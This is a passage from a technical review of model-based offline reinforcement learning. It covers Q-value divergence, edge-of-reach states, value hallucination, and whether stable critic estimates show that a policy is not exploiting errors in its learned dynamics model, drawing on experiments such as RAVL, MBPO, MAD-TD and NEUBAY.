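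The size of $c$ depends on how the network generalises. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) identifies this self-excitation as the main cause of divergence and examines how strongly an update at one input changes the network's output at another. In a simple two-layer network, this influence can stay large far from the data, because the network becomes a linear function when its inputs are large. Tilting a straight line to raise it at one point raises it even more at points further out.

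Policy improvement adds an upward bias. The critic overestimates the value of some unfamiliar actions and underestimates others, and training shifts the policy towards the overestimated ones, so the overestimates enter the targets. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to the critic's errors, which no new data can correct in offline training.

### Untrained actions and untrained states

Model-free offline methods run into this problem through actions. Their critic trains on recorded state-action pairs, but its targets use the current policy's action in the next state, which may be unlike anything in the dataset. Sims and colleagues point out that the critic therefore has to be trained on both the states and the policy actions that its targets use, except at the end of an episode, where there is no future value to estimate.

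Recordings of whole episodes meet the requirement on states, because each next state also starts the following transition, but they often fail the requirement on actions.

A learned model removes the difficulty with actions, since the policy can try any action in the model and the critic can train on what follows. However, rollouts are short, and the critic's value at the last state of a rollout is used in a training target even though the policy never acts from that state in that rollout. The critic still trains at that state if other rollouts pass through it earlier. A state that rollouts can reach only at their final step is called an edge-of-reach state.

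Formally, let rollouts of length $k$ start from states in the dataset, and let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability (or density) of state $s$ at step $t$ under policy $\pi$. In a deterministic model, $s$ is an **edge-of-reach state** if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \ \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \ \text{ for every } \pi \text{ and every } t < k$$

The paper's formula counts from $t = 1$, but the critic also trains on starting states, at step 0, so the definition has to exclude those as well. When transitions are random, almost any state may have some tiny chance of appearing early, so the paper requires this chance to be below a small threshold instead of exactly zero.

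Suppose the walker never leans more than 10 degrees in the recorded data, and its lean can change by at most 2 degrees a step. In five-step rollouts, a lean of 19 degrees can occur only at the last step. The critic uses its value estimate at 19 degrees to train the estimate one step earlier, but it never gets data on whether a walker leaning that far recovers or falls. More rollouts don't help, because every rollout that reaches 19 degrees ends there.

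Sims and colleagues prove that an error $\epsilon$ at the last state of a rollout adds $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate at step $t$. In a five-step rollout, an error of 100 points at the end still adds about 96 points at step 1. This explains how an error in one value spreads to the others, but not why the estimates blow up, since the error shrinks slightly at each step back. The error grows only if the inflated estimates in turn raise the value at the end of the rollout. The policy strengthens this feedback, which $c$ describes, by heading for the states with the highest values.

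### The highest return that the rewards allow

One can often tell from the size of an estimate that the critic is wrong. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, then for every policy

$$\hat\eta(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_{\max} \;=\; \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

This holds however badly the model predicts the next state. Even if the model lets the walker fly, the return can't exceed the largest possible reward collected at every step forever. With a largest reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 1,000. An estimate of $10^{10}$ therefore contains a critic error of at least $10^{10} - 1{,}000$, whatever the model gap is.

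The argument has an exception that matters in practice. When the model also predicts the reward, $r_{\max}$ has to be the largest reward that the model predicts, and a neural network that extrapolates linearly has no largest prediction. If the policy found a region where the model predicted rewards of $10^8$ a step, it really would earn $10^{10}$ in the model. The critic would then be right about the predicted return, and the whole error would be model gap. To exclude this, one has to check the predicted rewards or clip them to a known range. (With SAC, the bonus for random actions also counts towards the ceiling.)

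### Taking away the model's errors

Sims and colleagues tested the usual explanation, that model error is to blame, by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics while keeping the short rollouts from recorded states. They used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets for offline reinforcement learning, and MOBILE, at the time one of the strongest methods that subtract a penalty where the members of a model ensemble disagree. If model error were the only problem, performance should have held steady or improved.

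The table gives the scores before and after the replacement, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data come from throughout that policy's training, and "medium-expert" data come from both that policy and an expert.

| Robot | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
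| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

The walker collapsed on all three datasets, while HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, lost little or even gained slightly on two of them. This is consistent with the recursion, because whether the error grows depends on how the critic generalises on a given task and on which states lie at the edge.

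Replacing the learned model with a perfect one also reduced MOBILE's penalty to zero, because a perfect model has no uncertainty. The drop from 115.2 to 7.7 therefore can't be attributed to accuracy alone. The runs whose estimates passed $10^{10}$ are a more useful comparison, because they used a learned model without a penalty. On the walker's medium-expert data, training without the penalty failed with both the learned model and the perfect one, so the penalty must have been correcting for something other than model error.

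A more gradual version of the experiment had a similar result. Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions and trained MOPO, an older method that also subtracts an uncertainty penalty. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true predictions, even though they tuned the penalty's weight from 1 to 200.

#### Checking the rewards

The ceiling argument would fail if the learned model produced enormous rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, value estimates of $10^{10}$ would require rewards of about $10^8$ a step. As their second piece of evidence, Sims and colleagues recorded the rewards that the policy received in the model. On the walker these averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. On HalfCheetah they averaged 4.89 in the model and 5.01 in reality, and on Hopper 2.37 and 2.44. With rewards below 10, the ceiling is 1,000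 at most, so practically all of an estimate of $10^{10}$ is critic error.

They also take the match as a sign that the model is largely accurate over short rollouts and so unlikely to be vulnerable to exploitation, but this inference is weaker. A model that wrongly kept a stumbling walker on its feet could also predict about 4 points a step, and over a whole episode the missing falls might add hundreds of points to the predicted return. The audit shows that the model's rewards did not cause the explosion, but there could still be a substantial model gap.

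#### Correcting 0.4% of the states

The most direct evidence comes from a toy problem where the critic's values can be changed directly. The state is a point in the plane, and an action moves the point by a chosen amount. Rollouts start in a square around the origin and last 10 steps, although a full episode lasts 30. The policy trains on the true dynamics, so there is no model error.

The policy improved for the first 25 epochs. Between epochs 25 and 160, it began to target unobserved states and actions, whose values the critic could overestimate. After epoch 160, it reached the edge-of-reach states, the value estimates grew without limit, and performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of reward.

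Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but inserted the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states. This affected just 0.4% of the states over training, and it solved the problem completely. Such a small share can matter this much because the critic's other estimates ultimately depend on the values at the ends of rollouts, and because overestimated values at edge-of-reach states draw the policy towards those states.

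This shows that untrained edge values can cause an explosion on their own, and did so here. The evidence is less direct for the robots, because nobody knows the correct values to insert. It consists of the failure with exact dynamics, the ordinary size of the rewards, and how training responds when a method lowers the edge values.

### Lowering the values at the edge

The method they propose, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), keeps the short rollouts and drops the penalty for model uncertainty. Instead of the usual two critics it trains ten on most datasets, and each critic's target uses the lowest of their values at the next state:

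$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i_\phi(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

Where the critics have trained on similar data, they roughly agree, so taking the minimum barely changes the value estimate. At an edge-of-reach state, their values are guesses that can differ widely, and the lowest guess is much less likely to be an overestimate. An extra term in the training objective keeps the critics from becoming too alike. In the toy problem, the critics disagreed far more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL performed about as well as inserting the correct values.

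Taking the minimum over many critics was already established in model-free offline learning, where it lowers the value of unfamiliar actions and so keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. In RAVL, the critics train on actions that the policy itself takes in the model, so the minimum mainly affects unfamiliar states and the policy has more freedom to depart from the data.

With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets in the table, including 103.5 on the walker's medium-expert data, where MOBILE had fallen to 7.7. With learned models, RAVL averaged about 94 on the same datasets and MOBILE about 97. The comparison under true dynamics slightly favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of its extra term for those runs, whereas MOBILE's penalty is always zero under the true dynamics, so its weight has no effect. The retuning seems unlikely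 to explain a difference of almost 100 points.

If edge-of-reach states are the main problem, the long success of uncertainty penalties needs explaining. Sims and colleagues suggest it was accidental. Models tend to be uncertain far from the data, which is also where rollouts end, so penalizing uncertainty also lowers the values of edge-of-reach states. They found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics. These correlations are fairly weak, and the failure under true dynamics is better evidence for their explanation.

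Sims and colleagues qualify their conclusion by writing that edge-of-reach effects dominate on the main offline benchmarks because the models there are already highly accurate. They treat errors in the dynamics as a separate problem that may need its own penalty. On a harder benchmark, where the policy sees camera images, they kept the penalty for model uncertainty alongside RAVL because performance was better with it.

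Later work has mostly built on this diagnosis. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, extend the analysis and find that, without penalties, short rollouts lead to severe overestimation, which long rollouts reduce. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) likewise describes accumulated bias from bootstrapping as a drawback of short rollouts.

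### Values of states that don't exist

Bootstrapping from untrained states had caused trouble in model-based learning before, and in that case the model was partly responsible. In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a Dyna agent's model predicts states that the real environment never produces. The agent can't visit these states, so real experience never corrects their estimated values.

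Jafferjee and colleagues use the example of Borderworld, a grid with a goal in the middle and a border of squares that the agent can't enter. Almost everywhere, moving west takes the agent one square to the left. A neural network trained on such moves will probably predict the same result beside the border, and so place the agent inside it. If the critic starts with high values for unvisited squares, the target for walking into the border is high, and the agent may come to prefer the border to the goal. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states hinders learning.

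*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024), the expanded version of the paper, tests the hypothesis on a 42-by-42 grid. The experimenters deliberately added the flaw to an otherwise perfect model and set all initial values to 1. Three variants of Dyna that update the values of real states towards those of simulated states soon stopped improving, and they learned high values along the border, where there is no reward.

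Two other variants used a backward model, which predicts a state that might have come before a real one. They updated the value of the simulated earlier state towards the value of the real later state, never the reverse. Both collected far more reward.

The flawed model also gives no reward inside the border, so an agent that stayed there would earn nothing even in the model. The overestimate is therefore critic error, although a mistake in the model made it possible. The values stayed bounded because the critic was a table. Changing one entry in a table doesn't change the others, so $c$ is zero and the initial guess can spread but can't grow.

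A hallucinated state also differs from an edge-of-reach state in that the model may simulate transitions out of it. Some of the variants trained on simulated transitions out of the border, and the border's values slowly came down, but by then the agent had wasted much of its training.

The pattern also appeared without a planted flaw. With models learned from data on two simple benchmark tasks, Catcher and Puddleworld, the three variants that bootstrap from simulated states did worse than plain Q-learning, which uses no model. On a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, most variants beat Q-learning. Refitting the model during training changed some of the results but not the overall pattern. New data can correct a hallucinated value that is too high, because the agent is drawn to the place where the model is wrong, but if the value is too low, the agent stays away and never collects the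 data that would correct the model.

### When a bad model sets off the critic

Model error can also start a divergence, as it did when MBPO failed on the DeepMind Control Suite. Rewards there lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 every return lies between 0 and 100. On many of the tasks where MBPO failed, its critic's estimates either stayed near zero or fell to around $-10^8$. The ceiling argument also gives a lower bound on returns in the model. To earn $-10^8$ there, a policy would need rewards of about $-10^6$ a step, but the humanoid reward predictor that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil examined gave values near zero. Almost all of such an extreme estimate would therefore again be critic error.

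In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, however, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found that the critic's massive underestimation became much less pronounced when MBPO used a perfect model. They changed the simulator so that it could start from any stored state, then used it for MBPO's one-step rollouts. They concluded that modelling errors were the main cause of the underestimation, and suggest that inaccurate synthetic transitions conflict with the real ones, so the critic's targets keep shifting. MBPO also makes 20 updates for every real step, against one for SAC, which gives an unstable critic more chances to diverge before new data arrive.

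In their later work on the humanoid, rescaling the model's prediction targets was enough to stop the critic from underestimating values during online training, and the policy improved for the first time.

These results do not contradict those of Sims and colleagues. A value estimate outside the range that the rewards allow shows that the critic is wrong, but not why. Training without a penalty failed on the walker's data even with exact dynamics, whereas on the humanoid, repairing the model repaired the critic. Edge-of-reach states are also probably less harmful online than offline, because a policy that heads for an overrated state may reach it in the real environment, and the state then joins the data from which rollouts start. Sims and colleagues leave the online case for future work.

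Online, a perfect model let MBPO improve on tasks where it had previously learned nothing, but on four of the six tasks tested MBPO still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, which uses no model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil investigated another possible cause, the networks' declining ability to learn during long training. Periodically resetting the policy and the critic let MBPO with its learned model overtake standard SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot and improve somewhat on a third, humanoid walking. On the remaining tasks, MBPO still did no better than a random policy.

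## Why are stable value estimates taken as evidence against exploitation?

A value estimate of $10^{10}$ shows that the critic has failed. Researchers often also treat estimates that stay at a sensible level as a sign that the policy isn't relying on the model's errors. This argument has some merit, but how much depends on what "stable" means.

### Four meanings of "stable"

In the weakest sense, an estimate is stable if it stays bounded. Some critics can only output numbers within a range that the designer fixed, so their estimates stay bounded whatever they learn. If the range for the walker went up to 1,000, an estimate of 900 would be within bounds but more than double the steady walker's return of 400.

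An estimate can also be stable in the sense that further training no longer changes it. But it can converge to the wrong number, like the earlier estimate that settled 182 points too high. A well-fitted critic does not guarantee a good policy either. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) ruled out model error by using the true transitions and rewards, yet one run produced a successful policy at iteration 18 and a bad one at iteration 19. The researchers then saved each iteration's targets and refitted the network to them from 100 random starting points. The resulting policies varied widely in performance, which did not correlate with either training error or validation error.

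Sometimes a method counts as stable only because its estimates are lower than another method's. But if the real return is 300, estimates of 600 and 5,000 are both too high. A method can also produce lower estimates just because it subtracts something from them.

In the most demanding sense, a value estimate is stable if it stays close to the measured return. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, tested their method, CBOP, on three Hopper datasets. They averaged the critic's estimates over recorded states and compared them with the discounted returns that the trained policy collected in the true environment. The estimates were between 56 and 172 points too low on average, and even the largest value of estimate minus return was negative. CBOP lowers its estimates on purpose, and its policies scored above 100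 on all three datasets, so an estimate can be far from the measured return even when the policy is excellent.

Of the four, only the comparison with measured return can reveal a model gap, because the others don't involve the real environment.

The states and actions used to evaluate the critic also matter. Offline papers often plot the critic's average over the recorded states and actions, whereas $\hat Q(\pi)$ as defined earlier uses starting states and the policy's own actions. A policy is most likely to exploit the model away from the data, and the resulting inflated values raise the average over recorded pairs only if bootstrapping or generalisation carries them back to those pairs.

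### The case for the inference

The best argument for treating stable value estimates as evidence against exploitation is that exploitation should raise them. Training moves the policy towards whatever the critic rates highly. If the model overrates some behaviour and the critic learns from the model's predictions, the critic will overrate that behaviour too. The policy then adopts it, and the average estimate goes up.

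If the critic error stays near zero, any growth in the model gap widens the difference between the estimate and the real return by the same amount. Suppose a walker's real return is 250, and the policy finds a stride whose reward the model overestimates by 2 points per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate climbs to 450 while the real return stays at 250. An engineer who knows that a good walker earns about 400 would find the estimate suspicious.

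Stable value estimates can be useful evidence against exploitation even if they don't rule it out. Suppose inflated values appear in 80% of runs that exploit the model and 20% of runs that don't. An engineer who starts out thinking exploitation is 50% likely, then sees no inflation, should lower that estimate to 20%. But if only 30% of exploiting runs showed inflated values, the same observation would lower the estimate only to about 47%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how often a policy exploits its model without inflating the values.

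It also matters how often values are high for harmless reasons. For example, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites online methods, including $E^3$ and R-Max, that are optimistic about uncertain regions so that the agent will visit them.

#### What failed runs look like

Failed runs often have inflated values, which seems to support the inference. The unpenalised walkers of Sims and colleagues are an extreme example. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) reran SynthER, which adds samples from a generative model to the training data, on difficult simulated control tasks. Its Q-values quickly diverged on every task that it failed to learn. Jeong and colleagues found that a version of their method without conservatism learned no useful policy on 11 of 18 datasets, and that its target values diverged on Hopper data collected by a random policy.

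However, bootstrapping can account for all of these failures. They show that a critic's breakdown is usually visible in its estimates, but they provide little evidence about how often the estimates rise when the critic works properly and the model is wrong. Whether stable estimates are evidence against exploitation depends on that rate.

#### Few other signals offline

An engineer who trains a policy on hospital records can't test it on patients, but can track its value estimates throughout training with no extra work. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses these estimates as a training signal for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions unlike those in the data.

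In that analysis, the average Q-value over the dataset can start to fall once the learned policy is better than the one that collected the data, because CQL penalises the better policy's unfamiliar actions. The fall would then move the policy back towards the recorded behaviour, so one would expect to find a good policy at the peak of the curve. A low, steady curve late in training could come from a policy that has lost its best behaviour. CQL has no learned model to exploit, but the example shows that a low value curve is not enough to show that a policy is good.

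#### How papers use the inference

Researchers usually don't state the inference from stable values to an unexploited model. They name model error as the danger, then present a value curve as evidence that their method has dealt with it. Jeong and colleagues come close to stating the inference. Their method, CBOP, builds on value expansion, which adds several steps of predicted reward to the critic's value at the last state. They write that a naive version fails offline because of "model bias that can be exploited during policy learning". Their opening figure shows that target values diverge without conservatism and stay under control with it.

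This comparison can't show that the model was to blame, because CBOP's conservatism guards against both kinds of error. For each rollout length $h$ from 0 to $H$, CBOP computes targets with every network in an ensemble of models and every network in an ensemble of critics, which gives a mean $\mu_h$ and a variance $\sigma_h^2$. It then combines the lengths, giving more weight to those with less variance, and subtracts a margin:

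$$\mu = \sum_{h=0}^{H} \frac{1/\sigma_h^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}\,\mu_h, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{h=0}^{H}\frac{1}{\sigma_h^2}, \qquad y = \mu - \psi\sigma$$

If one rollout length gives a target of 380 with a standard deviation of 10, and another gives 440 with a standard deviation of 30, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The combined estimate is 386 with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so with $\psi = 2$ the critic trains towards 367.

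Each variance $\sigma_h^2$ includes disagreement among the critics and disagreement among the models. Setting $\psi$ to zero removes the protection against both, so the divergence that follows could come from either.

Jeong and colleagues treat each target as a noisy observation of the policy's value in the learned model, because the real value can't be observed offline. They warn that the value in the model may be strongly biased. Without the margin, even a precise and steady combined estimate could therefore be far from the policy's real value.

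### Five per cent of model data

MAD-TD, an online method that Voelcker and colleagues propose, has both well-behaved values and good real performance. It updates the critic and the policy many times after each real step to learn more from that step.

Frequent updates normally make a critic overestimate values. Voelcker and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk, using no model data and 1, 8 or 16 updates per real step. The critic's overestimation grew with the number of updates, even though the agent used the lower of two critics' values in its targets and a network design meant to prevent divergence. New data kept the values from exploding, but the early overestimation took a long time to fade.

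They suspected that the critic's values were inaccurate for actions that the current policy would take but that the stored data don't contain. To check, they set aside 5% of the transitions, reset the simulator to those states and let the current policy act. They then measured the error between the critic's estimates and their targets on the resulting true transitions. The error was smallest on the training data, larger on the set-aside transitions and largest on the transitions produced by the current policy.

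#### Why the policy's own actions matter

A simplified analysis shows why such actions can destabilise a critic. Suppose the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features and the data come from several older policies $\Pi_i$, while the current policy is $\Pi$. Let $D_i$ hold the frequency with which policy $i$ visited each state and action, let $P$ hold the transition probabilities, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Training is guaranteed to be stable if the matrix on the left is positive definite, which roughly means that updates pull the critic back towards its solution from every direction:

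$$\sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P\Pi) \;=\; \sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P\Pi_i) \;+\; \gamma\sum_i D_i\,P\,(\Pi_i - \Pi)$$

The first sum on the right is always positive definite. The last term is zero if the current policy also collected the data, but otherwise it can invalidate the guarantee.

This condition does not depend on the rewards. If every reward were doubled and the policy held fixed, this simple critic would settle at twice the values, just as steadily. Its stability is therefore no evidence of whether the rewards are right.

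#### What the model data changed

MAD-TD replaces 5% of each training batch, about 26 of 512 transitions, with predictions from a learned model. The model predicts the reward and next state from a stored state and the action the current policy would choose there. In the standard setup, each prediction covers one step, and the critic and policy get eight updates for each step in the real environment.

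Adding model-generated data removed the initial overestimation on the dog and humanoid tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite. In the dog-walking check, the critic's error on the policy's own actions fell to its level on held-out data. Real returns also improved. Without model data, more frequent updates on the dog tasks left returns flat or lowered them, but with it returns rose or held steady. When the model data was generated with random actions instead of the policy's, performance dropped almost to the level without model data. The benefit evidently came from training on the outcomes of the policy's own actions, not just from having more data.

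In the standard setup, which repeats each action for two steps, the critic could only output values between −300 and 300, while the rewards allow a true value of at most 200. The value curves therefore could not have shown an explosion for either version of the agent, though both versions could have overestimated considerably.

The results are still good evidence that MAD-TD did not seriously exploit its model, mainly because they include more than value curves. The returns come from the real environment. The error check used the true simulator, so a critic that had learned the model's mistakes would have tended to do badly on it. The check covers only single steps from stored states, but it can detect errors that a value curve can't.

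Voelcker and colleagues argue that a learned model should generalise better than a critic because training the policy favours actions that the critic overrates, while the model's errors are independent of that process. They found some support for this on the humanoid tasks, where small adversarial changes to an action shifted the critic's value estimate more when the critic had trained without model data.

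But the independence can't be complete. Once the critic trains on model data, it can learn the model's errors, and optimizing the policy against the critic then exposes the policy to them. This effect is probably small when model data makes up only 5% of the critic's training data. The model's quality still mattered, since smaller model networks gave lower returns, although a network with 64 hidden units still helped somewhat.

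#### When the share grows

In an appendix experiment, Voelcker and colleagues raised the share of model data. Most of the benefit came from a small share, and larger shares gave at most limited further gains on some humanoid tasks. Performance got worse at high shares, and they inferred that the agent had learned to exploit the model instead of solving the real task.

This experiment could have directly tested the inference from stable values, which depends on value estimates rising when the policy exploits the model. If the estimates had stayed low as the returns fell, the inference would have failed in the situation where it matters. However, the figures for these runs show only returns, so we can't tell whether the estimates rose.

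Unstable value estimates don't establish exploitation. Biased predictions can spoil the critic's training even when the policy gains no predicted return from them, as when MBPO's reward model predicted near-zero rewards for good behaviour. Distinguishing this from exploitation requires comparing predicted and real returns, as Janner and colleagues did for MBPO.

### Long rollouts instead of a penalty

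MAD-TD limits how much the critic learns from the model. NEUBAY, an offline method from Ni and colleagues, relies on the model far more but also keeps value estimates down.

NEUBAY has no penalty for uncertainty. To explain why, Ni and colleagues use a gambler's problem with two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. When an ensemble is trained on these data, its members' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out 99% of the time. NEUBAY trains its policy to do well on average across the ensemble's members and gives it a memory of the episode so far. The policy can then try the second machine and go back to the first if the second pays badly.

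For robots, NEUBAY uses an ensemble of 100 networks. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and uses a single network throughout. Because NEUBAY has no penalty, it needs another defence against overestimated values at edge-of-reach states, and Ni and colleagues found that the length of the rollouts provides one.

#### How rollout length affects the critic

The critic's one-step target at $(s_t, a_t)$ is $\hat r_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$, and the value in it has a target of its own, $\hat r_{t+2} + \gamma\,\hat Q(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2})$. Substituting that target, and repeating the substitution until the end of an $H$-step rollout, gives

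$$\hat Q(s_t, a_t) \;\leftarrow\; \sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H\,\hat Q(s_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

NEUBAY never computes this sum. It trains on one-step targets, and the formula describes their combined effect after the updates have passed values back along the rollout. (Its critic also takes the history of the episode as input, which the notation here omits.)

The critic's final value estimate has weight $\gamma^H$, and the rest of the total comes from the model. The table shows the effect at a discount factor of 0.99 when the critic's final estimate is 100 points too high and the model overestimates each reward by half a point.

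| Rollout length | Weight of the final value | Error from the final value | Error from the model's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.95 | 95.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 36.6 | 31.7 |
| 500 steps | 0.007 | 0.7 | 49.7 |

As rollouts lengthen from 5 to 500 steps, the total error falls from about 98 points to about 50, while the part due to the model grows twentyfold. Longer rollouts thus make the critic's estimates more stable by relying more on the model. This reduces the total error only if the model is accurate enough. If the model overestimated each reward by 2 points instead, the total error would rise from about 105 points to about 199.

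Ni and colleagues also prove a bound for a deterministic model and policy. If $\epsilon$ is the error in the final value and $\delta_j$ is the error in fitting the $j$-th target, counting back from the end of the rollout, then in essence

$$\big|\hat Q(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi_{\text{model}}(s_t,a_t)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{j}\gamma^{H-j}\,\delta_j + \gamma^H\epsilon$$

$Q^\pi_{\text{model}}$ is the policy's true value in the learned model, so the bound limits the critic error but not the model gap. Longer rollouts don't always lower even this bound, because each extra step adds a fitting error. If every fitting error equals $\delta$, the bound shrinks with rollout length only when $\epsilon$ is more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\delta$ here.

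#### Shortening the rollouts

NEUBAY ends a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold taken from the recorded data. At the standard setting of 1.0, the threshold is the largest disagreement in the dataset. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps. At a setting of 0.9, a rollout ends as soon as the disagreement exceeds that of 90% of the data, which typically happens within ten steps.

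The average score on the D4RL locomotion datasets was 80.1 at a threshold of 1.0, 69.6 at 0.999, 45.1 at 0.99 and 22.5 at 0.9. Across all the study's benchmarks, 16 of 28 datasets had scores of 5 or lower at the shortest setting. Ni and colleagues consistently attribute these collapses to severe overestimation, with average Q-values on the recorded data far higher than the policy's performance could justify.

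Rollout length mattered more than the type of critic. NEUBAY normally trains ten critics and uses the lower of two randomly chosen ones in each target, which also restrains overestimation. With standard SAC critics instead, the average locomotion score was about 70 with long rollouts and about 24 with short ones.

The failed runs had inflated values and the successful ones did not, but this is weak support for the inference because exploitation probably didn't cause the failures. They happened when rollouts stayed in the region where the ensemble agreed most, and so where the model was probably most accurate, which makes the critic a much more likely cause. The study supports the narrower claim that severe overestimation often accompanies a failing critic. It provides little evidence about what happens to the values when a policy exploits its model.

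Some datasets don't fit the general pattern. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the score was about 109 at both the longest and the shortest settings. In the smallest maze of the AntMaze benchmark, where a four-legged robot navigates to a goal, the short setting scored higher, at 86.0 against 66.1.

### What keeps the model's errors in check

Ni and colleagues recognise that long rollouts could replace the critic's errors with the model's, and they rely on two safeguards, one of which is truncation. When they fixed the length at 256 steps regardless of disagreement, the average locomotion score fell from 80.1 to about 71, and the score on the walker's medium data fell from 106.4 to 60.2. The critic's final value has a weight of only 0.08 after 256 steps, so the scores most likely fell because rollouts continued into regions where the model was unreliable. The paper's table for these runs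 lists scores but not value estimates, so readers can't tell from it whether a value curve would have shown any sign of the problem.

Truncation depends on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong, so it can't catch an error that all of them share. Ni and colleagues argue that truncation can work with less accurate uncertainty estimates than a penalty can, because the ensemble only has to place severe errors beyond the threshold, not rank every state correctly.

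The other safeguard is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the model's network to a fixed size. If the network's last hidden layer has $k$ units and its output weights are $W$, the average predicted change in state satisfies

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[\hat s'] - s\big\| \le \sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$$

After $H$ steps, the predicted state can therefore be at most $H\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$ away from where it started. This bound grows linearly with the number of steps, which rules out exponential growth. But a prediction can stay within the bound and still be wrong. For example, a model could easily satisfy it while predicting that a falling walker stays upright.

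Ni and colleagues tested the effect of layer normalisation by replaying recorded sequences of actions in the model and comparing the predicted states with the true ones. The worst errors exploded in 16 of 18 combinations of training and test data without layer normalisation, and in none with it. This is good evidence about compounding errors but weaker evidence about exploitation, because the actions came from recordings and not from a policy trained in the model.

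Other training choices also help limit the value estimates. On 11 of the 12 locomotion datasets, the best setting gave real data at least half the weight in training, compared with the 5% that earlier methods often used. NEUBAY also very slowly trains the part of the network that handles memory, and Ni and colleagues suggest that this curbs overestimation simply by slowing learning. They chose both settings separately for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. They recommend monitoring overestimation, but the reported scores don't show how well an engineer would do using only the value curve.

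### Where NEUBAY does badly

If exploitation can occur alongside stable values, a natural place to look for it is in the datasets where NEUBAY's long rollouts failed to produce good policies. On Hopper's medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2, while several other methods scored over 100. The standard deviation over six runs was only 7.2, so a few unlucky runs can't explain the shortfall. Shorter rollouts did worse, scoring 2.3 at a threshold of 0.99. But the score rose to 105.8 when Ni and colleagues subtracted an uncertainty penalty with a coefficient of 0.2 from the predicted rewards. A coefficient of 0.04 made no real difference, and a coefficient of 1.0 gave 74.0.

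One explanation is that the unpenalised policy was exploiting the model, and that the penalty kept it out of the regions where it could do so. However, Sims and colleagues showed that a penalty can also lower the critic's values at the ends of rollouts. Exploitation is the more plausible explanation because the final value has little weight in long rollouts, but lower critic values remain a possible one.

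If the value estimates stayed low while the policy scored 54.2, this might be exploitation that a value curve doesn't reveal. The appendix plots value estimates next to returns for the different thresholds, but its discussion of overestimation is about the short rollouts, not this case. A low average over recorded states and actions also wouldn't show how the critic valued the states that the policy reached in the model.

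NEUBAY's scores in AntMaze were much worse, averaging about 29 over six datasets, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method. It scored almost nothing in the large mazes. Many of the failed agents stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls. A penalty had helped in Hopper, but on the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY made some progress, even the smallest penalty reduced the average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

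Ni and colleagues mainly blame a lack of exploration and the difficulty of modelling a robot's contact with its surroundings over long periods. An agent that keeps walking into a wall might be following a model that predicts it can pass through, like the Dyna agent in Borderworld, but they did not test for this.

Even an accurate value curve would be of limited use in these mazes. In NEUBAY's version of the task, the agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never gets there has a return of −100. A critic that settles at −100 would be stable and correct, even though the policy never reaches the goal.

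## Can a policy exploit its model while value estimates stay stable?

A policy can exploit its model while value estimates stay stable, because a critic trained on the model's predictions learns the return the policy would get in the model. If that return differs from the return in the real environment, the critic can still fit it exactly and converge to a stable but incorrect estimate.

### A critic that is right about the wrong model

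Suppose the critic trains only on model data and training succeeds completely. At every state and action, its estimate then equals its average target:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \widehat T,\; a'\sim\pi}\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

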